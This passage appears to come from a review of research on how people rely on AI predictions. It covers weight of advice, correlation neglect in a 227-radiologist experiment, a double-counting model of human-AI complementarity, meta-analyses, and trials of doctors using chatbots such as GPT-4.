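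Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked participants to predict whether a defendant would be re-arrested, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Some saw the model's prediction immediately, while others answered first and revised their answer after seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore bring people closer to the right overall level of reliance without helping them see where the model is better.

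The benefit of the model's help also depended on the form of the answer. With that help, participants' probability estimates were better than unaided estimates, but their yes-or-no answers were about as good as unaided ones. Fogliato and colleagues had already found that participants' probabilities did not map consistently onto their yes-or-no answers. A person might therefore estimate the risk more accurately without making a better decision.

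### Whether participants could have known the best answer

A fair benchmark also requires that participants could in principle have found the best answer. Hullman and colleagues argue that many experiments don't meet this requirement. They examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI, published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 had tasks with a right answer that participants could not be sure of, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, 7 in every experimental condition and 3 in some. Hullman and colleagues later published the paper under a new title, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025).

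They illustrate the problem with an imagined study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants learn that a model predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and that they lose $0.50 each time they book a flight that is delayed or decline one that is on time. They also see a confidence score for each prediction. The researchers don't tell them how common delays are or exactly what the confidence score means. Participants who see explanations follow more of the model's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

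The best decision can depend on how often flights are delayed. Suppose the model correctly predicts 80% of delayed flights and 80% of on-time ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a flight it predicts will be delayed has an 80% chance of being delayed, and participants should decline it. If only 10% are delayed, the chance is 31%, and they should book it. A participant who assumed the wrong frequency might score badly on the researchers' measure despite reasoning correctly.

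The scoring can also be unclear. In 25 of the 39 studies, researchers paid participants by one rule and judged their answers by another, and 14 paid everyone the same regardless of their answers. Suppose a study pays participants equally for avoiding a missed illness and avoiding an unnecessary treatment, but the researchers judge the missed illness as four times as bad. This lowers the threshold for treatment from 50% to 20%, so participants who don't treat a patient with a 30% chance of being ill are marked wrong even though they followed the rule that set their pay.

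If a task is fully specified, Hullman and colleagues can distinguish four errors a participant may make: starting with the wrong base rate, misreading the display, updating incorrectly, and choosing the wrong action for the resulting probability. Each error needs a different remedy. Even with a full specification, a participant may have misunderstood the instructions.

Hullman and colleagues argue that a study that relies on what participants already know about flights, instead of giving them a base rate, also tests whether their beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. Real decisions don't come with a base rate or a table of costs, but leaving out the costs doesn't make an experiment more realistic, because people's real-life goals don't automatically carry over to it. Someone booking a real flight may care about missing a wedding, but in the study they have to guess what the researchers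 want. If a study is partly about people's own knowledge, Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for their prediction first and treating it as one of the signals.

Hullman and colleagues use the ideal Bayesian as a standard for measuring how people's reasoning departs from it, so they can accept another objection, that nobody reasons this way. They also accept other standards if researchers justify them as carefully.

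Many results hold despite this criticism. If participants knew neither the base rate nor the costs, a randomised experiment can still show that a prediction or an explanation raised accuracy, but not that the less accurate group reasoned badly. Similarly, only one of the five conditions in the hotel-review experiment gave participants the model's accuracy, so some of the discrimination loss in the other four may reflect missing information rather than poor judgement.

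### What the framework needs and what it misses

To measure how much people rely on a model, researchers need people's answers from both before and after they see the model's output. Otherwise, researchers can't separate the output's influence from what people would have answered anyway (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024). In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer first.

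But asking for an answer first can change how people use the model, as the re-arrest experiment suggests, so the results may not apply to a hospital where doctors see the prediction as soon as they open a patient's record. Participants who see the prediction immediately never give an independent answer. Guo and colleagues represent the human answer as a draw from the distribution of people's answers to the same case. This method can describe a group, but it can't show whether a particular person changed their mind.

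The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the model's. On a multiple-choice question, someone might first choose A, see that the model chose B, and settle on C. The person might also correct a wrong answer that they and the model had both chosen. Raees and Papangelis include this second outcome in their table of possible results, but a reliance level excludes it because the person and the model initially agreed.

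When predictions are numerical, people can do better than the benchmark that is supposed to be their upper limit. If the hospital manager, whose typical error is 10 patients, has to choose between their own forecast and the model's, the benchmark is the model's error of 8. But if the two forecasts' errors are independent, the best weighted average of the forecasts has an error of only 6.25. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet cover such combined answers. This affects their own analysis of the re-arrest probabilities, because participants could choose a figure between their own and the model's.

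Measuring a discrimination loss doesn't identify its cause. A doctor may misjudge how reliable the model is for a certain kind of patient, or how reliable their own judgement is. Guo and colleagues note that better information about the model would address the first problem, and feedback on the doctor's own record would address the second. To tell which is needed, researchers could ask doctors how likely they think the model is to be right, and how likely they think they are to be right themselves, then compare the answers with the outcomes.

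## How people weigh predictions, and what double counting costs

People who receive a numerical prediction don't have to choose between it and their own estimate, because they can settle on a figure in between. Psychologists measure how far people move with a simple experiment. A participant makes an estimate, sees a piece of advice and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the participant moves:

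weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the hospital manager first expects 110 emergency patients, sees the model's prediction of 100 and settles on 107. The manager has moved 3 of the 10 patients towards the prediction, so the weight is 0.3. It would be 0 if the manager ignored the model and 1 if the manager adopted its prediction.

Experiments with human advisers have repeatedly found that people give advice an average weight well below one half, so they tend to stay close to their first estimate. Whether that is a mistake depends on how accurate the two sources are. If the manager's typical error is 10 patients, the model's is 8 and the errors are independent, the best weight for the model's forecast is 0.61. A weight of 0.3 gives an error of 7.4, which is better than either forecast alone but worse than the best possible 6.25. If the errors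 have a correlation of 0.5, the same weight gives an error of 8.5, and the manager would do better to adopt the model's forecast. In both cases the manager still does better than without the model, so giving good advice too little weight loses only some of its benefit.

The average weight people give a model's prediction also doesn't show whether they adjust their estimates more when the model has more to add. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a finding that people with private information weigh AI advice naively.

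### Do people discount algorithms or favour them?

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is demonstrably more accurate than they are, and called this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines algorithm appreciation as being more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a person.

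Both findings can be true, because they rest on different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues compared reliance on an algorithm with reliance on one's own judgement, while studies of algorithm appreciation compare reliance on identical advice from an algorithm and from a person. A manager might give a forecast a weight of 0.4 when it comes from a model and 0.3 when it comes from a colleague. This shows algorithm appreciation, but the model still gets less than the best weight of 0.61.

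Later work suggests that whether people resist or favour an algorithm's advice depends on the task, the person and what they know about the algorithm. Castelo and colleagues found more aversion on subjective tasks that seem to need human insight, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems that the researchers described as accurate, or that participants had seen perform well. Aversion is also often stronger among experts, which may not be a bias, because experts have more evidence of their own and should often give advice less weight than a novice would. Researchers have to estimate how much weight experts should give a model before they can judge whether experts weigh it correctly.

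### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this for professional radiologists. The 227 participants assessed chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Most participants worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 were staff at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology.

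The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw a model's predictions, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This gave four conditions: the X-ray alone, with predictions, with history, and with both.

The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic image-recognition model published in 2019 and trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, saw 50 X-rays with its predictions and learned that it used only the image, not clinical history. They also had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

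For each possible finding, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that it was present. Phrases such as "unlikely" and "possible" marked sections of the scale. The radiologist also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest).

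The researchers used three designs, because each has a weakness that another avoids:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Order of the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each condition, and no patient twice |
| 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings |
| 35 | 50 | Every patient first without predictions, then with them |

The first design can't show how one radiologist's view of one patient changes. The second can, but a radiologist might remember the patient. The third doesn't depend on forgetting, but it mixes the effect of the prediction with the effect of a second look.

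Most of these conditions have no definitive test that every patient receives, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to assess all the patients using both the X-ray and the history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%.

### Predictions did not help on average

By this standard, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a source gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. The model scored 0.85. A statistical combination of the radiologists' reports and the model's predictions scored 0.88, so the radiologists could gain from using both.

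The table shows how the two kinds of information changed how far a radiologist's probability was, on average, from the model's and from the correct answer (1 if the finding was present, 0 if not). Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Gap from the model | Gap from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 0.212 | 0.226 |
| Effect of predictions | −0.040 (0.003) | +0.003 (0.004) |
| Effect of clinical history | −0.001 (0.002) | −0.009 (0.004) |

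Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' answers and the model's by a little under a fifth. That would mean a weight of advice of roughly 0.2 if each of them had closed the same share of the gap. But their answers became no more accurate, and they took about 4% longer. Access to clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses. Predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the model gave a finding a very low probability, and reduced it when the probability was between about 20% and 60%. They also improved accuracy for radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it for those who had been confident that a finding was absent. An ideal user would not lose accuracy in this way.

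These results depend partly on whose judgement counts as the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the average view of the other participants, the model was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of radiologists. The benefit of clinical history was larger (−0.014) when those other participants had seen the history, and disappeared (+0.003) when they hadn't. The Mount Sinai specialists had seen it, so some of the measured benefit may reflect agreement between people who read the same notes. But a standard set without the history omits relevant evidence, so the +0.003 result doesn't show that the history is useless.

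Martin (2026) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, using yes-or-no answers for all 15 assessments that came with predictions. Accuracy was 90.09% without predictions and 90.61% with them. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more, by about 0.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of calibration. This fits the idea that people need to know how reliable they are to judge when to follow a model. But it is only an association, and it was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration.

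### Comparing the radiologists with Bayes' rule

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' final probabilities with those that Bayes' rule would give. They described each radiologist's updating with two weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + d × log(odds from own evidence).

Under Bayes' rule, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio is calculated among patients whose X-rays and notes look the same to the radiologist. A radiologist can depart from the rule in two ways. They can give the model too little weight relative to their own evidence, in which case b is smaller than d. They can also use the wrong likelihood ratio, by treating the prediction as independent of what they had already seen. This second error is called correlation neglect, or "signal dependence neglect" in the paper's more general version.

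Correlation neglect can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist looks at a cloudy X-ray and gives a probability of 60%. The model usually gives about 70% for X-rays that look like this, but this time it gives 30%. Since 30% is twice the base rate, a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of their own judgement counts it as evidence for the finding and raises their estimate to 78%. But 30% is unusually low for such an X-ray, so the radiologist should lower their estimate.

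The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without predictions. A radiologist's report without the prediction served as their own evidence. A machine-learning method then estimated the correct probability from the radiologist's reports and the model's predictions together. Radiologists don't give exactly the same answer each time they read an X-ray, so the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to correct for this inconsistency. They then fitted the equation under three assumptions:

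| What the radiologists are assumed to do | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the prediction as independent of their own evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allow for dependence within the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allow for dependence across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first assumption fits the data best, and statistical tests reject the other two in its favour. The radiologists therefore seem to have given the model too little weight and mistakenly treated its prediction as independent.

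These errors can partly offset each other on average, but not in each case. For example, the doctor who estimates a 10% chance of illness and sees a prediction of 15%, where the base rate is 4%, would arrive at about 17% with the estimated weights. If the doctor's evidence is separate from the model's, the right answer is 32%, so 17% is far too low. If the doctor already knew everything the model used, the right answer is 10%, so 17% is too high.

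Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the radiologists' assessments by how correlation neglect would affect them, then compared the predictions' actual effect with the effect they would have on an ideal user. A negative effect means the predictions brought assessments closer to the correct answer.

| Effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of assessments | Radiologists | Ideal user |
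|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and no further than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by these shares, the radiologists' effects average almost exactly zero, while the ideal user's effects average −0.077, about a third of the original gap. Some of the ideal user's effect may come from correcting the radiologists' own miscalibration rather than from the model's information.

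The evidence for correlation neglect is stronger than the evidence that radiologists distrusted the model. After the researchers corrected each radiologist's reports for miscalibration, the two weights became almost equal, at 0.60 for the prediction and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence. The assumption that radiologists treated the two as independent still fitted better than the alternatives. The researchers don't claim to know whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the model worked. The radiologists varied widely, and 48% of them improved with predictions.

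### Giving each case to one party

If experts can't use a prediction well, a hospital might do better to give each case either to the model or to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues used the experimental results to calculate the best policy for deciding, based on the model's prediction, whether to use the model alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the prediction. They assumed that the model costs nothing to run and that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' treatment recommendations that a typical radiologist considers a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding.

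For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. This is because the model alone does better than a radiologist who sees its prediction when it gives the finding a very low probability, and a radiologist does better without the prediction when that probability is intermediate. Compared with sending every patient to an unassisted radiologist, the policy that minimises errors also saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient. Showing radiologists the prediction would be much more attractive if they used it ideally, because they would then be at least as accurate in every case as either the model or a radiologist alone.

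Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the model, rather than to a radiologist who sees the model's prediction. They calculated this policy from past cases and did not test it. The calculation treats one finding at a time, but a radiologist who must read an X-ray for a second finding saves little time by skipping the first. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew that the model had already removed the easy cases. Participants had only the experiment to become familiar with the model, so the result may not hold after months of practice or feedback. The researchers leave open whether the result applies to other kinds of AI assistance, such as generative AI.

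### Gain equals marginal value minus a penalty

The radiologists' results show that double counting can cancel the benefit of a good prediction. Amin and colleagues prove that the benefit a person gets from a prediction is its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it, so the benefit disappears when the penalty is as large as the marginal value.

For squared error, the proof is short. Let Y be the true value, δ* the ideal estimate from both sources and δ the person's actual estimate. The person's error splits into two parts:

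Y − δ = (Y − δ*) + (δ* − δ).

The first part is the error that remains after ideal use of all the evidence. It has no correlation with anything the person could calculate from that evidence, including the second part. The average squares therefore add up:

E(Y − δ)² = E(Y − δ*)² + E(δ* − δ)².

Subtracting both sides from the error of the person alone gives

gain = v(A | H) − E(δ* − δ)².

The first term is the marginal value of the prediction, and the second is the penalty. The prediction harms the person whenever the penalty exceeds the marginal value. The identity assumes that the person makes the best use of their own evidence when working alone.

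To calculate the penalty for double counting, Amin and colleagues return to their model of cues, with overlap λ and precisions τₕ for the person's estimate, τₐ for the prediction and τ₀ for what the person knew beforehand. A person who treats the prediction as independent weights all three by their precision. They expect a squared error of 1/T, where T = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ. Because the shared cues make the person and the model err together, the actual error is

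1/T + 2λτₐ/T².

The person is therefore less accurate than they believe, as well as less accurate than they could be.

### When the prediction helps and when the model should act alone

Without the model, the person's squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τₕ). Comparing this with the error above shows that the prediction helps if

τₐ > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τₕ).

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and any informative model helps, even though the person double counts, because most of the model's evidence is new to them. If the overlap is above one half, a weak model does harm, because the person gains little new evidence and counts a lot of old evidence twice.

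The model alone has a squared error of 1/(τ₀ + τₐ). It does better than the person with the prediction if 2λτₐ(τ₀ + τₐ) > τₕT, which means that τₐ is above

[τₕ − 2λτ₀ + √((τₕ − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτₕ(τ₀ + τₕ))] / (4λ).

Complementarity requires a model strong enough to help the person but not strong enough to do better alone. Such a model exists only if

λ < 1/2 + τₕ / (2(τ₀ + τₕ)).

Suppose τ₀ and τₕ are both 1 and the overlap is 0.67. These values describe the hospital manager with ten cues when we count precision in units of ten cues and divide squared errors by 100. The manager's error without a model is 0.500.

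| Model's precision | Marginal value | Penalty | Error of person with prediction | Error of model alone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.511 | 0.769 | Person alone |
| 0.68 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.500 | 0.595 | Person, with or without the prediction |
| 0.90 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.488 | 0.526 | Person with prediction |
| 1.10 | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.476 | 0.476 | Person with prediction or model alone |
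| 1.30 | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.463 | 0.435 | Model alone |

A model with precision below 0.68 leaves the manager worse off than having no prediction. Between 0.68 and 1.10, the manager with the prediction does better than either the manager or the model alone. Above 1.10, the model alone does best, although the manager still does better with the prediction than without it. The penalty from double counting grows as the model improves, but the prediction's marginal value grows faster.

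In this example, double counting raises the manager's squared error by at most 2%, when the model's precision is about 0.29. The benefit that the manager misses is larger. With a model of precision 1.30, an ideal user would have an error of 0.427, slightly better than the model alone, while the manager who double counts has an error of 0.463.

The range of models that give complementarity shrinks as overlap rises:

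| Overlap | Prediction helps the person above | Model alone is best above | Models that give complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.56 | 0 to 2.56 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1.55 | 0 to 1.55 |
| 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.68 to 1.10 |
| 0.85 | 1.40 | 1.00 | None |

With these precisions, complementarity disappears above an overlap of 0.75, and it is then better to use either the person or the model alone, whichever is more accurate. For example, the ten-cue model that shares eight cues with the manager would lower an ideal user's squared error from 50 to 47.4 but raise this manager's to 51.1.

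(The last row describes a model that could not exist at every precision. Overlap can't be larger than τₕ/τₐ, because the model can't share more cues than the person has. With an overlap of 0.85, the model's precision can be at most 1.18, so the prediction never helps this manager at all.)

Amin and colleagues conclude that if models keep improving and people keep double counting, the model should eventually decide alone. That point never comes for an ideal user, so the case for automation in this theory comes entirely from people's mistakes. Better training or displays could therefore postpone the point at which the model should take over.

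The theory also assumes that the person gives the model's prediction its full weight, which the radiologists may not have done. If the person counts only a fraction w of the prediction's precision, then by the same algebra even a weak model helps whenever the overlap is below 1 − w/2. This limit rises from 0.50 at full weight to 0.87 for someone who counts about a quarter of the precision. Underweighting therefore reduces the harm from double counting, and telling people to trust a model more could make them less accurate unless they also learn to allow for the evidence they share with it.

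### What the theory leaves open

These tables are theoretical until someone measures how much people's evidence overlaps with the model's in real work. The radiology experiment shows that the radiologists' evidence and the model's were related, but it doesn't estimate what share of the model's cues the radiologists already had.

Amin and colleagues don't model learning, so their double-counting person makes the same mistake however many cases they see. In practice, people change how they use a model. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's flags at first and 12% by the second year, and patient mortality did not change. They may have learned which flags to believe, or they may have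 become used to agreeing. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the flags that radiologists stopped rejecting were correct.

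## Whether people with predictions outperform either alone

An ideal user of a prediction does at least as well as both the person alone and the model alone. The 227 radiologists fell short of that, and most experiments have found similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of these experiments, meaning a statistical summary of their results.

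The review covers work published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on people using language models. A search of three databases found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. To qualify, an experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The 74 papers describe 106 experiments, which provide 370 comparisons because many tested several versions of a system or measured performance in several ways.

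To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of performance, with a small correction for sample size. People with a model did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 worse than the people or the model alone, whichever was better (0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be 6.4 points above the people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two. When any single experiment or paper was left out, the 0.23 figure stayed between 0.19 and 0.28.

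### Where people gained and lost

Results differed by task. People choosing from a fixed set of options did 0.27 worse with the model than the better of the two did alone. People creating something, such as a text or an image, did 0.19 better, but this estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and its interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48).

It mattered more which party was stronger. If people alone were better than the model, people with the model beat both, by 0.46. If the model was better, people with the model did 0.54 worse than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and equally accurate models:

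| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That may be right, but the same pattern can appear even if everyone is equally good at judging when to trust themselves. Suppose a hospital manager's forecasts have a typical error of 10 patients, the manager's errors are independent of the model's, and the manager always gives the model's forecast a weight of 0.3.

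| Model's typical error | Error of the better party alone | Error of the manager with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.1 |

The manager uses every model in the same way. The resulting forecasts are more accurate than either the manager's or the model's alone when the model is weaker or slightly stronger than the manager, but less accurate than the model's when it is much stronger. Someone who stays close to their own first estimate will therefore tend to look skilled if they forecast better than the model, and unskilled otherwise.

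### Objections to the average

The experiments differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular use. Almost all of the variation between results (97.7%) reflects real differences rather than chance. Participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, and doctors may use a medical model differently than online workers use a tool for spotting fake reviews. The type of participant didn't significantly affect the results in the 2024 meta-analysis, but the experiments were too varied to rule out an effect.

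Another objection is that many experiments left participants little room to improve on the model, as in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. This can explain why people failed to beat the model, but not why they did worse than it, since a participant who copied every answer would have matched it. The average loss of 0.54 therefore shows that people did worse by departing from the model's answers, although in many experiments they could not have known that the model was better.

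Comparing people who use a model with the better of the person or the model alone is also slightly unfair to the combination. When the person and the model have similar ability, the one with the higher score has probably had some luck, so that score overstates how well either would do again. This bias matters most in small experiments, some of which used as few as 15 cases. It can't explain much of the combination's loss where the model alone scored far higher than the person.

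The design of the experiments limits the conclusion more seriously. In over 95% of the systems, the person received the model's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the model in advance. Their average result was 0.22 above the better of the two alone, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide almost no evidence on whether dividing the work helps or hurts.

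Outperforming both the person and the model may be the wrong goal. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a poorly performing person and model can meet this standard together and still do poorly, and that the standard ignores the size of the gain and the time it takes. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of loss. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a hospital might reasonably keep a person involved who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents rare, very serious errors.

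### The same pattern with generative AI

The 2024 results mostly concern older systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The two sets of studies hardly overlap.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Comparisons with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
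| Difference from the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Comparisons with the better party alone | 370 | 171 |
| Difference from the better party alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

It is unclear whether the loss against the better party is larger in 2026. The estimate is higher, as we would expect if models had improved and people's habits had not, but the intervals overlap, and removing outlying experiments reduces the 2026 loss to 0.20. Only 54 of the 451 newer experiments tested the AI alone, which is necessary to measure this loss. The gain over the person alone includes speed as well as accuracy. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

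In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had hoped that people working with generative AI would outperform both the person alone and the AI alone at creative work. The 2026 average gives little support for this. Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over the person alone, which was not the case in 2024. These comparisons are between experiments that differ in many other ways, so they suggest what to test next but don't establish causes.

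AI agents carried out nearly all of the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on another company's model recheck 30 more. That agent agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude a full paper and found no errors in the extracted numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check, and different models may make the same mistakes.

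### Doctors using a chatbot

A language model's answers depend on what its user chooses to ask, so the user doesn't usually get a single prediction. Researchers can measure whether access to a chatbot helps, but they can less easily tell whether people combined its information well with their own.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial led from Stanford University between November 2023 and April 2024. The trial gave 92 doctors up to five written cases, with open questions about what to do next, such as how to follow up a lump in the lung. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as well as their usual reference sources, while the other half had only the usual sources. Panels of experts had drawn up a list of reasonable answers for each case, and graders awarded points without knowing who had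 written each answer.

| | Average score | Cases scored |
|---|---|---|
| 46 doctors with usual sources | 35.7% | 197 |
| 46 doctors with GPT-4 as well | 43.0% | 178 |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7% | 25 |

After allowing for differences between doctors and cases, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. The graders gave credit for good suggestions but did not deduct points for bad ones. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that, because GPT-4 tends to write long answers, doctors who used it may have scored better partly by writing more.

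The trial can't show whether the doctors added anything to GPT-4. The interval for the difference runs from doctors with GPT-4 scoring 9 points below GPT-4 alone to 7 points above it, because the researchers ran the model only five times on each case. They also pasted each case into GPT-4 in full, with a prompt they had refined beforehand. The doctors wrote their own questions after basic training, and most of them did not use language models every week. The score for GPT-4 alone therefore measures what the model could do with the full case and a refined prompt, and the doctors may have got different answers from it.

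An earlier trial by largely the same group, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, had a less encouraging result. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The interval for the benefit runs from −4 to 8 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed advice that contradicted their first impression, but they tested neither explanation. UVA Health, one of the hospitals involved, reports in *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* that the researchers thought the model's high score might also reflect the quality of their own prompts.

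*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* warns against concluding from the two trials that chatbots help with treatment but not with diagnosis. The trials differed in their tasks, the information available and the scoring.

### Trials from 2026

Newer trials of doctors also find gains over some comparisons but not others. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors listed up to three diagnoses, and the list included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which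 made a gain easier to achieve than in real practice. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

A trial by Kremer and colleagues compared an AI system with ordinary search. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises the results for 82 doctors who diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 22.2% of cases before they consulted a certified AI system and 33.3% afterwards. Accuracy rose about as much with conventional tools, from 23.3% to 35.0%. Doctors with the AI system were faster, taking 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

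*AI Consilium* (2026) describes another 2026 trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians using AI diagnosed better than those using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. It also describes a meta-analysis in which clinicians using language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, though with a substantial risk of bias.

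These results don't show how a doctor weighed a particular answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer by showing physicians a fixed answer. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from a system based on Meta's Llama 4, with the medical sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own.

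The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The published counts imply that the system alone was right in 87.5% of them, so the physicians again improved but remained less accurate than the system. At least one of the two, physician or system, was right in 94.0% of decisions, but always choosing the correct one would require knowing the answers.

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger that citations will persuade physicians to abandon correct answers. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported the system. But the physicians couldn't know which answers were wrong, so the table covers all the decisions in which exactly one party was right.

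| Physician's view of the citations | System right | Physician right | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 121 | 23 | 84% |
| None supports the answer | 50 | 25 | 67% |

Following the system when a citation seemed to support it was a good policy, even though it failed in some cases. On these figures, following it without a supporting citation would have been better on average too. Physicians gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one 17 times, but failed to adopt its right answer 61 times. Their larger loss came from following it too little. (A few of them may have had good reasons for confidence that the counts don't show.)

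The study of physicians had no control group, and in Kremer and colleagues' trial, doctors improved by a similar amount with ordinary tools. But reconsidering their answers alone is unlikely to explain the physicians' improvement, because they switched to the system's answer in all 110 cases they corrected.

### The public and a chatbot

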